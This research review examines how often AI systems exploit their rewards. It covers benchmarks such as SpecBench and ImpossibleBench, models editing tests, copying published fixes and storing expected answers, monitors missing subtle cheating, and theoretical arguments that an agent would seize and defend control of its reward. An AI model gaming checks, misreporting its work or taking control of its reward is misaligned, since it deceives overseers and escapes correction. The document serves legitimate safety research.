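Suppose an exploit needs three parts, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of supplying any one of them. An independent attempt supplies all three only once in a million. A guided search that always continues from the highest-scoring candidate can need far fewer attempts, depending on when the score rises:

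| When the score rises | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|
| After each part | about 300 |
| After the second part and again after the third | about 10,100 |
| Only after the third part | about 1,000,000 |

If the score rises after each part, finding each part takes about 100 attempts. If it first rises after the second part, a single attempt has to produce the first two parts together, which takes about 10,000 attempts, and the third part takes about 100 more. If only the complete exploit raises the score, the score gives no reason to keep a partial one, so the search does no better than independent sampling.

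Search can easily build up a program that cheats by storing the expected answers to its tests gradually, because each stored answer passes one more test, but a program for breaking into the scoring software may earn no reward until the last part works.

### One loop of an evolutionary search

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, built 12 versions of a search loop in which a language model improves programs, routes or prompts. The loop keeps a population of up to 15 scored candidates. At each step, it picks one or more parents from the population, shows them to the language model and asks for a better version. An evaluator scores the new candidate, which joins the population. If the population then exceeds 15, the loop deletes the lowest-scoring candidate.

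The rule for picking parents affects how quickly an exploit spreads to later candidates. One rule always picks the highest-scoring candidates. Another picks the top candidate about half the time, the next a quarter of the time, and so on. Under the first rule, an exploit that outscores everything else appears in every later prompt, where the model can copy or extend it. In best-of-n, the same exploit could become the final answer but would not affect the other attempts.

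### A radio and a hallucinated goal

A 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, which Dharna and colleagues retell, shows how partial credit can lead a search to an exploit. An evolutionary algorithm set the switches that connected transistors on a circuit board. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, running at 25,000 cycles per second. The researchers made the problem harder by leaving out capacitors, which normally set the timing. They gave credit for any measurable signal, for the right frequency and for a steady rhythm.

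The algorithm produced a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Because the score rewarded even noise, an amplifier earned credit before its output resembled the target. The scorer also sampled the signal for only 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency, so a signal that was steady for a moment could pass. The algorithm could not have found this exploit in a simulation of the board that left out the surrounding radio waves.

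A stronger search may also find exploits that weaker searches miss. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained agents to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in NetHack's dungeon, and gave them extra reward based on a language model's judgements of what looked like progress. Their agent appeared to succeed in 40 percent of attempts, on a task where earlier methods had often failed.

According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent stayed on the first level instead of going down to look for the Oracle. It hunted, killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold. Eating it made the character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance at random. When a monster beside the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success.

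Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit. Klissarov and colleagues speculated that the additional reward made the search more powerful and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. That is plausible, but the reward may only have made hunting and eating monsters more attractive, which would help with this exploit without improving the search in general.

### Guided and independent search at equal cost

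Guided search does not always find better solutions than independent sampling. Sakarvadia and colleagues compared the two methods on five tasks, giving each the same number of tokens. Guided search usually did better at finding a short route through 100 cities, while independent sampling usually did better at packing circles into a square. On every task, several of the 12 guided loops beat independent sampling, but which loops did so varied by task. Because the comparison included only two versions of independent sampling, guided search had more chances to produce the best result by luck.

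The candidates in a guided search also became more alike over time, and the scores of the first 15 tended to predict the final result. The most reliable method was to use part of the budget for independent attempts and start the guided search from the best of them.

These comparisons measured legitimate progress, but exploits probably follow a similar pattern. A guided search that settles early on a legitimate design may never try an exploit, while one that finds an exploit among its first candidates will tend to refine it. Two searches with the same budget could therefore differ in whether they end with an exploit.

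One of the five tasks, CloudCast, did produce exploits. The model had to write a program that finds a cheap way to copy data between cloud providers. The score is 1/(1 + c), where c is the cost in dollars. Genuine programs generally scored no higher than about 0.01, which corresponds to a cost of $99. Exploiting programs typically scored above 0.015, or a cost below about $66.

In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a program that searched the chain of functions that had called it for names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner". It then tried to use those functions to score alternatives and return the best one. Sakarvadia and colleagues discovered the exploits by reading programs, then removed every result above 0.015. This rule is crude because it would also delete a real breakthrough and keep an exploit that scored 0.014. Still, a sudden rise past the level where legitimate programs stop improving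 is a good reason to read the code.

### SpecBench

Coding agents often work in a loop, writing a program, running its tests and using the results to revise it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such agents' test results overstate the quality of their programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel, whose reference solution has about 110,000.

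Each task comes with a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the first set, in which each test checks one feature. The second set stays hidden and checks whether the features work together. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may combine all three in a single query. The reference solution passes both sets. The measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

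gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents about 2,000 times in total. Codex used an OpenAI model, Claude Code used Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and OpenCode used several other models. They combined these agents with three search strategies:

- AIDE is a tree search in which every node is a complete program. It picks the most promising node, then drafts, debugs or improves a program from there.
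- Linear search revises a single program again and again and returns the last version.
- Autoresearch also revises a single program but keeps the version with the best visible score.

Nearly all combinations of agent and strategy passed almost all the visible tests, but their hidden scores differed widely. Claude Code had gaps of about 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. With Codex, the tree search gave the best hidden score and Autoresearch gave the largest gap, but with OpenCode, the tree search gave the largest gap. So no strategy was safest for every agent, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of strategy mattered less than the model's capability.

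The worst gaps were much larger on big tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The number of tests per line of code may explain part of this trend. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, while the long ones average 54 for 45,600 lines. That is about 10 tests per thousand lines for the short tasks and about 1.2 for the long ones. Larger programs have more places for an exploit, but here they also have fewer tests per line, and an experiment that held tests per line constant could separate the two effects.

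### More steps, larger gaps

Zhao and colleagues measured the gap at each search step and found that it never vanished, which suggests that early, unfinished drafts are not its only cause. For Codex and Claude Code, the average gap over the middle half of runs started fairly small and rose at later steps. The 90th-percentile gap remained high throughout and often grew. Autoresearch's average gap was flatter but also stayed above zero.

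The gap can grow even when the programs improve. If the visible score rises from 60 to 95 percent while the hidden score rises from 50 to 70, the gap grows from 10 to 25 points. A program that fails every test, meanwhile, has no gap. On the C compiler task, some runs of the tree search had a gap of zero because their compilers did not work.

The same research group had earlier followed agents for 100 steps on 43 tasks in which they had to produce faster routines for graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. The agents saw how fast each routine ran on its own. The researchers also measured how fast a full model trained with the routine, and labelled the result as reward hacking if the routine was faster on its own but failed in the full model or did not speed up its training.

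The gap between success on the visible measure and success on the real one grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that early steps produce most of the legitimate gains and that later ones increasingly select exploits. That may be right, but the gap can also include honest work of little value. If a routine takes up 2 percent of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only about 1 percent, which measurement noise could hide.

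The researchers also had the agent review its own search for signs of exploitation. When it did this after each new best score, the hacking rate fell from 78.5 to 59.1 percent on the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on ten algorithm-design problems, so the review does not reliably reduce hacking.

### Exploits and unfinished work

Four programs from the SpecBench study show how different the causes of a gap can be.

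| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The first program is an exploit. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" identified each test program, looked up the answer and produced code that printed it. The tree search had produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler earlier in the same run, but it selected the lookup table because that had a higher visible score. The proxy reward rose by 44 points, while the true reward, measured by the hidden tests, fell by 43.

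The database is harder to classify. Its routines for joining, grouping and filtering each passed their own tests but did not share the information needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate hacking, but it still fits the broad definition of an exploit, as the boat's unplanned circling did. However, the agent may not have produced a better database, in which case the search lost nothing by selecting this one.

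The supervised compiler shows that a gap can arise without any optimisation against the visible tests. Its developers built it with Opus 4.6 and checked it against a different, much larger test suite. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, because the other suite never tested for this. The 14.5-point gap reflects what that suite left untested, and a hidden test set with different omissions would have given a different number.

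Zhao and colleagues sorted the generated programs by type of failure and found few deliberate exploits and many more failures to combine features or handle unusual inputs. The gap is therefore a good measure of how far visible tests overstate quality, but it doesn't reliably show how often search finds a rare exploit.

That distinction also matters for the benchmark's finding that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, had smaller gaps. All the models had nearly the same visible scores, so the smaller gaps came from higher scores on the hidden tests. These stronger models also produced more genuine solutions and fewer programs whose features failed to work together. This is good evidence that stronger models finish more of the job, but it provides little evidence about whether they are less likely to find or use a lookup table. The strongest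 models still had gaps, and the comparison mixes models that ran in different coding agents.

Improving the visible tests narrowed the gap on only some tasks. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 to 9 points, which is consistent with an agent that could do the work but had lacked a reason to. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. The agents on those tasks may have been unable to do the harder work even when the score rewarded it.

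### Long searches for an answer key

A system may think of an exploit but fail to carry it out. In its March 2026 analysis of BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, Anthropic counted two successful attempts by its model to recover the answer key and sixteen failed ones. Counting only the successes would have missed eight out of nine attempts. A larger budget might turn some of these failures into successes, even if the model became no more inclined to try.

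The SpecBench experiments varied the number of steps, so their results do not show how longer reasoning alone affects how often exploits appear. Each step had a fixed limit of 10 minutes, or 20 for compiler tasks, and gave the agent new test results, so more steps meant more feedback as well as more thinking. A cleaner experiment would keep the feedback and the number of attempts fixed and vary only the reasoning tokens available before each answer.

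### Searching again after each patch

Developers usually close an exploit once they know about it, but continued search can find others. In a hide-and-seek experiment described by Dharna and colleagues, the hiding team first learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the playing area and penalized leaving it. Later, the hiders learned to push ramps through the new boundary so that the seekers could not use them, and the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes by exploiting the simulated physics.

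In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) turned this cycle of search and repair into a systematic experiment called SocioHack. It has 72 simulated sets of rules, including 32 based on real regulations with known loopholes that legislators, courts or companies later closed. The researchers removed those repairs and gave a language model a role under the original rules, such as a traveller who earns points for arriving cheaply. The prompt did not tell the model to look for loopholes.

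In each round, the model writes six strategies. A second language model translates each strategy into actions and computes the score. Another step turns every successful loophole into a written patch and adds it to the rules in the next prompt. A strategy that violates a patch earns nothing. Reinforcement learning then updates the first model before the next round.

The researchers compared this method with three kinds of search that leave the model unchanged, giving each method 60 strategies per set of rules. Best-of-n drew all 60 strategies at once, with no patches in the prompt. Repeated prompting added the patches to each new prompt. Evolutionary search combined and altered high-scoring strategies. The table shows the average share of known loopholes that each method found.

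| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, but no method was best throughout. Repeated prompting found fewer real loopholes than best-of-n, even though the model was shown which ones were already closed. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's fixed weights, which keep its output close to what it would have written anyway. The fictional worlds had the same structure as the invented regulations but used settings such as magical academies and interstellar alliances, so that remembering real cases would help a model less. All four methods still found at least half of the loopholes there, so memory of real regulations probably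 doesn't fully explain their success.

The percentages depend on a language model's judgement of whether a strategy matches a known loophole. The model agreed with human labels in 93 of 100 test cases. Some strategies are broad enough to match several loopholes, so the totals do not count separate discoveries. One plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten known loopholes.

Widening the search by raising the model's sampling temperature, which makes its outputs more varied, seemed to turn up more loopholes. Across three sets of rules, reinforcement learning found an average of 57 percent of the known loopholes at a temperature of 0.3, 70 percent at 1.0 and 80 percent at 1.5. The results for individual sets were noisy, so the trend is only suggestive. Increasing the penalties for bad outcomes as much as 20-fold delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how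 many the model eventually found.

### Whether the supply ran out

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five sets of rules, continuing to patch each loophole as it appeared.

| Rules | Different loopholes found | Round with the best score | Share of known loopholes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 30% |
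| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 80% |

The model kept finding new loopholes throughout the 100 rounds, but they became less valuable. For airline tickets and credit cards, it reached its best score almost immediately. By the final round, no strategy passed under four of the five sets of rules, and only 17 percent passed under the airline rules. The model apparently had trouble writing any strategy that complied with all the accumulated patches.

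The count of different loopholes probably overstates how many distinct weaknesses the model found, because many patches blocked the wording of a strategy but left the underlying weakness in place. The model then learned to describe much the same scheme in language that complied with the patch, as it did in the drug-patent and credit-card cases. Patches that addressed the weakness itself might have reduced the supply of loopholes much faster.

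Even so, the search missed between 20 and 70 percent of the known loopholes, depending on the rules. After 100 rounds on the salary-cap rules, the model had found only 12 loopholes, but it had also found fewer than a third of the known ones, so the low count did not mean that the rules had few loopholes.

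## Whether stronger models exploit their rewards more often

A model that can find many exploits may still use few of them. The hacking rate is the discovery rate times the use rate, and greater capability can raise the first while lowering the second. For example, a weak model that finds an exploit in 10 percent of tasks and uses 80 percent of those it finds would hack in 8 percent of tasks. A stronger model that finds an exploit in 60 percent of tasks but uses only 5 percent of them would hack in 3 percent.

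The stronger model's low hacking rate is less secure than the weak model's. If a new prompt or another round of training raised its use rate to 80 percent, the stronger model would hack in 48 percent of tasks. The weak model could not exceed 10 percent, because it finds no exploits in the other 90 percent of tasks.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks in which the exploit is easy to find. It takes problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real software projects, and alters their unit tests to contradict the written specification. One version changes a single expected answer, and the other adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, but they were told to follow the specification if the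 tests conflicted with it and not to change the tests. A model that passes has therefore cheated. Because the models can easily find the test file, the pass rate mostly reflects how willing a model is to cheat and how well it does so.

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. On the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer, GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 54 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 48 percent. The two newer Claude models were exceptions to the trend, since they cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. The kind of task mattered at least as much as the model, because GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 percent of the short LiveCodeBench problems with the same alteration.

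The wording of the prompt greatly changed how often a single model cheated. On LiveCodeBench problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 percent under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The network and the available exploits were the same, so nearly all of that change must have come from the use rate. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, an option to hand the problem to a person cut GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 percent and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49 to 12 percent. The option had much less effect on Opus 4.1, which cheated slightly less than GPT-5 without it but more with it.

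Other instructions have had little effect on reward hacking. Rogero reproduces a June 2025 table from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The hacking rate was 80 percent under the original prompt and between 70 and 95 percent under four alternatives, and "Please do not cheat" left it at 80. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven agents worked on synthetic machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and 57.1 percent of runs counted as reward hacking. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, although the agents often recognised that their submissions were invalid. Perhaps the strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* worked better because it gave a stuck model something else to do, whereas a model that is only told not to cheat must choose between cheating and failing.

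### Copying the published fix

The best evidence that stronger models exploit their rewards more often comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of real bugs, an agent with internet access can look up the published fix, as the Qwen Team's agents did in training. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor had a second model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without showing it which had passed. The second model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix. When Cursor removed the project history and blocked almost all internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The score of Opus 4.6, an earlier model, fell by less than one point.

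Cursor also tested several effort settings on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related set of tasks. Effort controls how much a model reasons and acts before it finishes, so it is close to a search budget. The table shows how many percentage points scores fell when Cursor blocked access to the history and the internet.

| Effort | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
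| Low | – | 3.3 | 5.2 | – | – |
| Medium | – | 1.6 | 4.0 | – | 1.1 |
| High | 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Extra high | – | 5.1 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Maximum | 0.3 | 4.3 | 9.1 | – | – |

At high effort and above, the drop grew with each new Opus model, but the two GPT models show no such increase. For Opus 4.8, the drop was about twice as large at the two highest effort settings as at the two below them, which fits the idea that a longer search finds more exploits. The low settings don't follow this pattern, though, and differences of a point or two may be noise.

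A drop in score is an indirect measure of hacking. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in about 55 percent of all tasks (63 percent of 87.1) but lost only 14 points when it no longer could, so it could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks by itself. A model good enough to solve every task unaided would show no drop even if it copied every answer. The near-zero drop for Opus 4.6 may therefore mean that it rarely looked up fixes, or that it looked them up mainly where it didn't need them. Jain adds that the number of hacking attempts depended on the prompt and rose when Cursor told the model to work without stopping.

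### Flat trends and very low rates

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend toward more cheating in stronger models. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must break into a simulated system and recover a hidden string while keeping to stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any attempt to go outside the task's scope or break its rules, whether or not it works. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 percent of 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent and GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent. The rates for Anthropic's two models were 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. AISI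 concludes that training methods substantially affect cheating and that raw capability is only part of the explanation. But the tests covered only five recent models from two developers, a narrow range of capability, so they could have missed a trend over a wider range.

METR reached a different result for one of the same models. According to Rogero, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it wasn't supposed to see. METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR did not consider Sol's result a robust measure of its ability.

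A time-horizon estimate can depend on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, and it succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 30 and fails honestly in 30. Its success rate is 70 percent if cheating counts as success, 57 percent if the tester discards those runs and 40 percent if cheating counts as failure. Tasks of that length fall within the model's time horizon under the first two rules and beyond it under the third.

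Some of the newest models have very low hacking rates. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports hacking rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The rate was 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places, and several open-weight models were among the worst. Capability alone is unlikely to explain a nearly 80-fold spread among recent models. The grouping by company suggests that the spread is due more to how each developer trains its models.

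OpenAI ran its newer GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour, a category broader than reward hacking. OpenAI had also changed the data and grading used in training, so the result shows that a developer can lower the rate in a newer model, but not what added capability would have done without those changes.

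### Mixed on frequency, clearer on sophistication

Rogero reviewed much of this evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in September 2026 and reached a mixed verdict on whether stronger models hack more often. Zhao and colleagues' *SpecBench*, which found smaller gaps in stronger models, is evidence against the idea, and Cursor's audit is evidence for it. Newer Claude models cheated less than an older one in *ImpossibleBench*, but even newer ones relied more on copied fixes in Cursor's tests. Training that discourages a model from editing tests may do little to stop it from searching the web for the answer.

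The review is more confident that stronger models hack in more sophisticated ways. Its examples run from the circling boat to the attempts to find and decode the BrowseComp answer key. Collected incidents are a biased sample because people publish the striking ones, and newer agents have far more tools to misuse. But the boat agent could not have decoded an answer key, however willing it was, so the ability to find and carry out difficult exploits must have grown. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that successful difficult hacks should become more common once models pass the ability threshold for them. It does not settle whether further improvement would make them more or less frequent.

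### When the task gets harder

How often a model tries to hack its reward can depend heavily on the test. The forum post quotes METR's finding that o3 tried to hack in 1 to 2 percent of its attempts at two sets of research and general tasks. Its rate was much higher on other tests.

| Test of o3 | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| METR's research and general tasks | 1–2% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, standard tasks | 11.8% |
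| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, hard tasks | 19.6% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, conflicting SWE-bench tests, with a way out | 12% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, conflicting SWE-bench tests, no way out | 49% |

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests whether difficulty is one of the reasons. Its agents clean data, search logs, speed up programs and rebuild damaged files, and each step has a standard and a hard version. The hard version has the same exploits but 2 to 10 times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and misleading files. None of the 13 models hacked less on the hard version.

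| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increase for the two Claude models is small enough to be chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain an increase across the whole set. Capability did not predict the standard hacking rates well. Opus 4.5 and o3 completed the most tasks, at 88.5 and 87.9 percent, yet one never hacked and the other hacked 11.8 percent of the time. Across all 13 models, the correlation between task success and hacking is about 0.26.

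Thaman attributes the increase to the honest route taking more effort relative to the shortcut, which would raise the use rate. Discovery may also have risen, because an agent that works longer has more chances to open a file that reveals the answer. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard tasks and 12 on the standard ones.

Results for longer chains of tasks support the first explanation. Hacking rose moderately as chains grew to four tasks, then sharply at five, and levelled off at six and seven. The fifth task is the first that the grader checks against hidden data, so the agent can no longer confirm for itself that its work is right. If the increase had come from extra chances to find an exploit, it would have been more even. However, each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the shape of the curve is less certain than the increase on hard tasks.

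METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Rogero, METR also found models returning to reward hacking on harder tasks. Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, using elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric. The same model's score hardly changed when Cursor closed off its access to known fixes.

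If models hack mainly when they are stuck, each stronger generation will look more honest on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose every model hacks on 1 percent of the tasks it can solve and 20 percent of those it can't. A model that can solve half the tasks will hack on 10.5 percent of them, while a stronger model that can solve 90 percent will hack on 2.9 percent. If the stronger model is then given a new set of tasks and can solve only half, its rate will rise to 10.5 percent. Since people give stronger models harder work, the rate in practice might not fall even if the benchmark rate does.

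### What the comparisons mix together

In Pan and colleagues' simulations, an agent that had learned an exploit simply performed it, so larger networks could not lower their exploit rate by leaving known exploits unused. The training of commercial language models can raise or lower the rates at which they discover and use exploits. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers try to detect and prevent hacking during training and to reduce it in released models, but that models may also have had chances to learn hacking strategies during training. A model that rarely uses familiar exploits may therefore have been trained against those exploits in particular. Comparisons between models from different developers mix differences in this training with differences in capability.

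Stronger models probably recognise tests more often, which could raise or lower their hacking rates. OpenAI acknowledges that test awareness limits what the Astra evaluations show, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In one of Jain's cases, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 with a program that already contained the repair. When the bug didn't appear, the agent inferred that someone had fixed it, and looked for that fix instead of working one out.

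Detection may also get harder as exploits become subtler. Zhong and colleagues used language models to monitor transcripts known to contain cheating. The monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of it on the short LiveCodeBench problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Suppose a weak model hacks crudely in 10 percent of runs and a monitor catches 88 percent of those cases, while a strong model hacks subtly in 15 percent of runs and the monitor catches half. The published rate would be 8.8 percent for the weak model and 7.5 percent for the strong one, even though the strong model hacks more often.

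Thaman checked 50 runs that the benchmark's automatic rules had passed as honest and found no missed exploits. By the 3/N rule, as many as 6 percent of such runs could still contain one, about the same as the average hacking rate in the study. Asking the model is not a reliable alternative. AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all in 87 percent of its cheating cases.

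### Measuring discovery separately

Researchers can measure discovery directly only on tasks whose exploits they already know. *BAITBENCH* plants shortcuts in its tasks, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to embed exploits in any environment so that a program can reliably detect their use. Researchers could run a model on such tasks under three sets of instructions, with the same search budget each time. The figures below are invented and continue the example of the weak and strong models.

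| Instructions | What the result measures | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | Hacking rate | 8% | 3% |
| Do the task, after a description of the exploit | Use rate | 80% | 5% |
| List the exploits and demonstrate them | Discovery when looking | 15% | 75% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives discovery rates of 10 and 60 percent under ordinary instructions. The third row is higher because the model is deliberately searching for exploits. The difference could be much larger in practice. EleutherAI's Qwen model, for example, seldom used exploits unless told to look for them. Demonstrating an exploit matters because a model can name a plausible weakness that doesn't exist, or a real one that it can't exploit. If a model refused to list exploits, or deliberately listed only a few, discovery would look too low.

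The second row has its own weakness, because the model may read a description of an exploit as permission to use it or as a trap. The row also covers exploits the model would never have found unaided. If the model uses simple exploits more readily than elaborate ones, the division gives the wrong discovery rate, so researchers should calculate the figures for each exploit separately. They could then repeat the experiment with 10 and 100 times the search budget to see whether discovery keeps rising while the hacking rate stays flat.

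Low use rates take many runs to measure. At a use rate of 5 percent, a 95 percent chance of seeing the model cheat at least once requires about 60 runs in which it knows the exploit, by the 3/p rule. At a use rate of 1 percent, it requires about 300.

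## When a limited planner would find and choose a plan to seize its reward

An agent that copies a published bug fix gets its reward within the same attempt. A plan to seize reward yields reward only while the system controls the process that delivers it. Ordinary benchmarks give a system no chance to carry out such a plan, so the case for expecting one rests mainly on theory. The best-known version of that case is in a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

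### The argument and its assumptions

An agent that learns from reward has to work out what produces the reward. It could come from doing the task, or from the physical process that reports on the task, such as a supervisor pressing a button. Both explanations predict the same rewards as long as the supervisor presses the button only for good work, but their predictions can differ if something else presses it.

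An agent that plans far ahead has a reason to test what determines its reward, because the result of one test can guide its choices for a long time. If the test shows that its reward depends only on the button, the plan with the highest expected reward is to take control of the button and prevent anyone from taking it back.

Cohen restates the argument's six assumptions in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The right-hand column below shows how much planning each one needs.

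| Assumption | Planning it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | Human-level |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | Unlimited in the exact form, though an approximation may be enough |
| 3. It has no strong built-in bias against the idea that reward comes from the physical process | None |
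| 4. Testing the two explanations against each other costs little | Unlimited, if the agent must find the cheapest test |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, it is probably possible for an agent with enough possible actions | None, but a possible plan may still be too hard to find |
| 6. The agent can probably beat a weaker player in any game that it is possible to win | Unlimited, if the agent must find every winning strategy |

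The argument does not require infinite computing power. Cohen defines a "sufficiently advanced" agent as one that could take over the world if it wanted to, and he does not make the same claim about human-level AI. But this definition assumes that the agent can already find a plan for taking over, so it leaves open how seizure becomes more likely as a weak planner improves.

Whether Assumption 3 holds depends on the agent's surroundings. Cohen accepts that it probably fails for an agent that has only ever played chess, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler idea than one involving a computer and the memory cell that records the win. He expects it to hold for agents that work in the real world, since they need a model of that world anyway.

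Cohen also estimates how likely each assumption is to fail, deliberately leaning towards optimism. He gives the second assumption a 40 percent chance of failing for at least 40 percent of extremely advanced agents. He gives a 10 percent chance that every such agent violates at least one assumption. These are personal judgements about agents far more advanced than the limited planners discussed here.

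### Planners without limits

The question is easier to settle for an idealized agent such as AIXI, which considers every environment a computer program could produce and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that no computer could run AIXI itself.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they arrive. A reward-maximizing agent can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Per step, using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if every world without a box gives perfect reward. The agent therefore starts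 using the box no later than when

P > 1/(2 − r̄).

This threshold is 91 percent for an agent that already earns 0.9 per step and 67 percent for one that earns 0.5. The agent may switch earlier, because the calculation assumes the best case for honest behaviour.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. Once the agent supplies itself with full reward, only a change to its program can reduce that reward. In a simplified case, they argue that the optimal reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive. This argument is the idealized reason to expect an agent to defend its control of the reward as well as gain it. But they assume that the agent has already explored enough to believe the box exists, and they note that only agents that no computer could run are guaranteed to find the best strategy.

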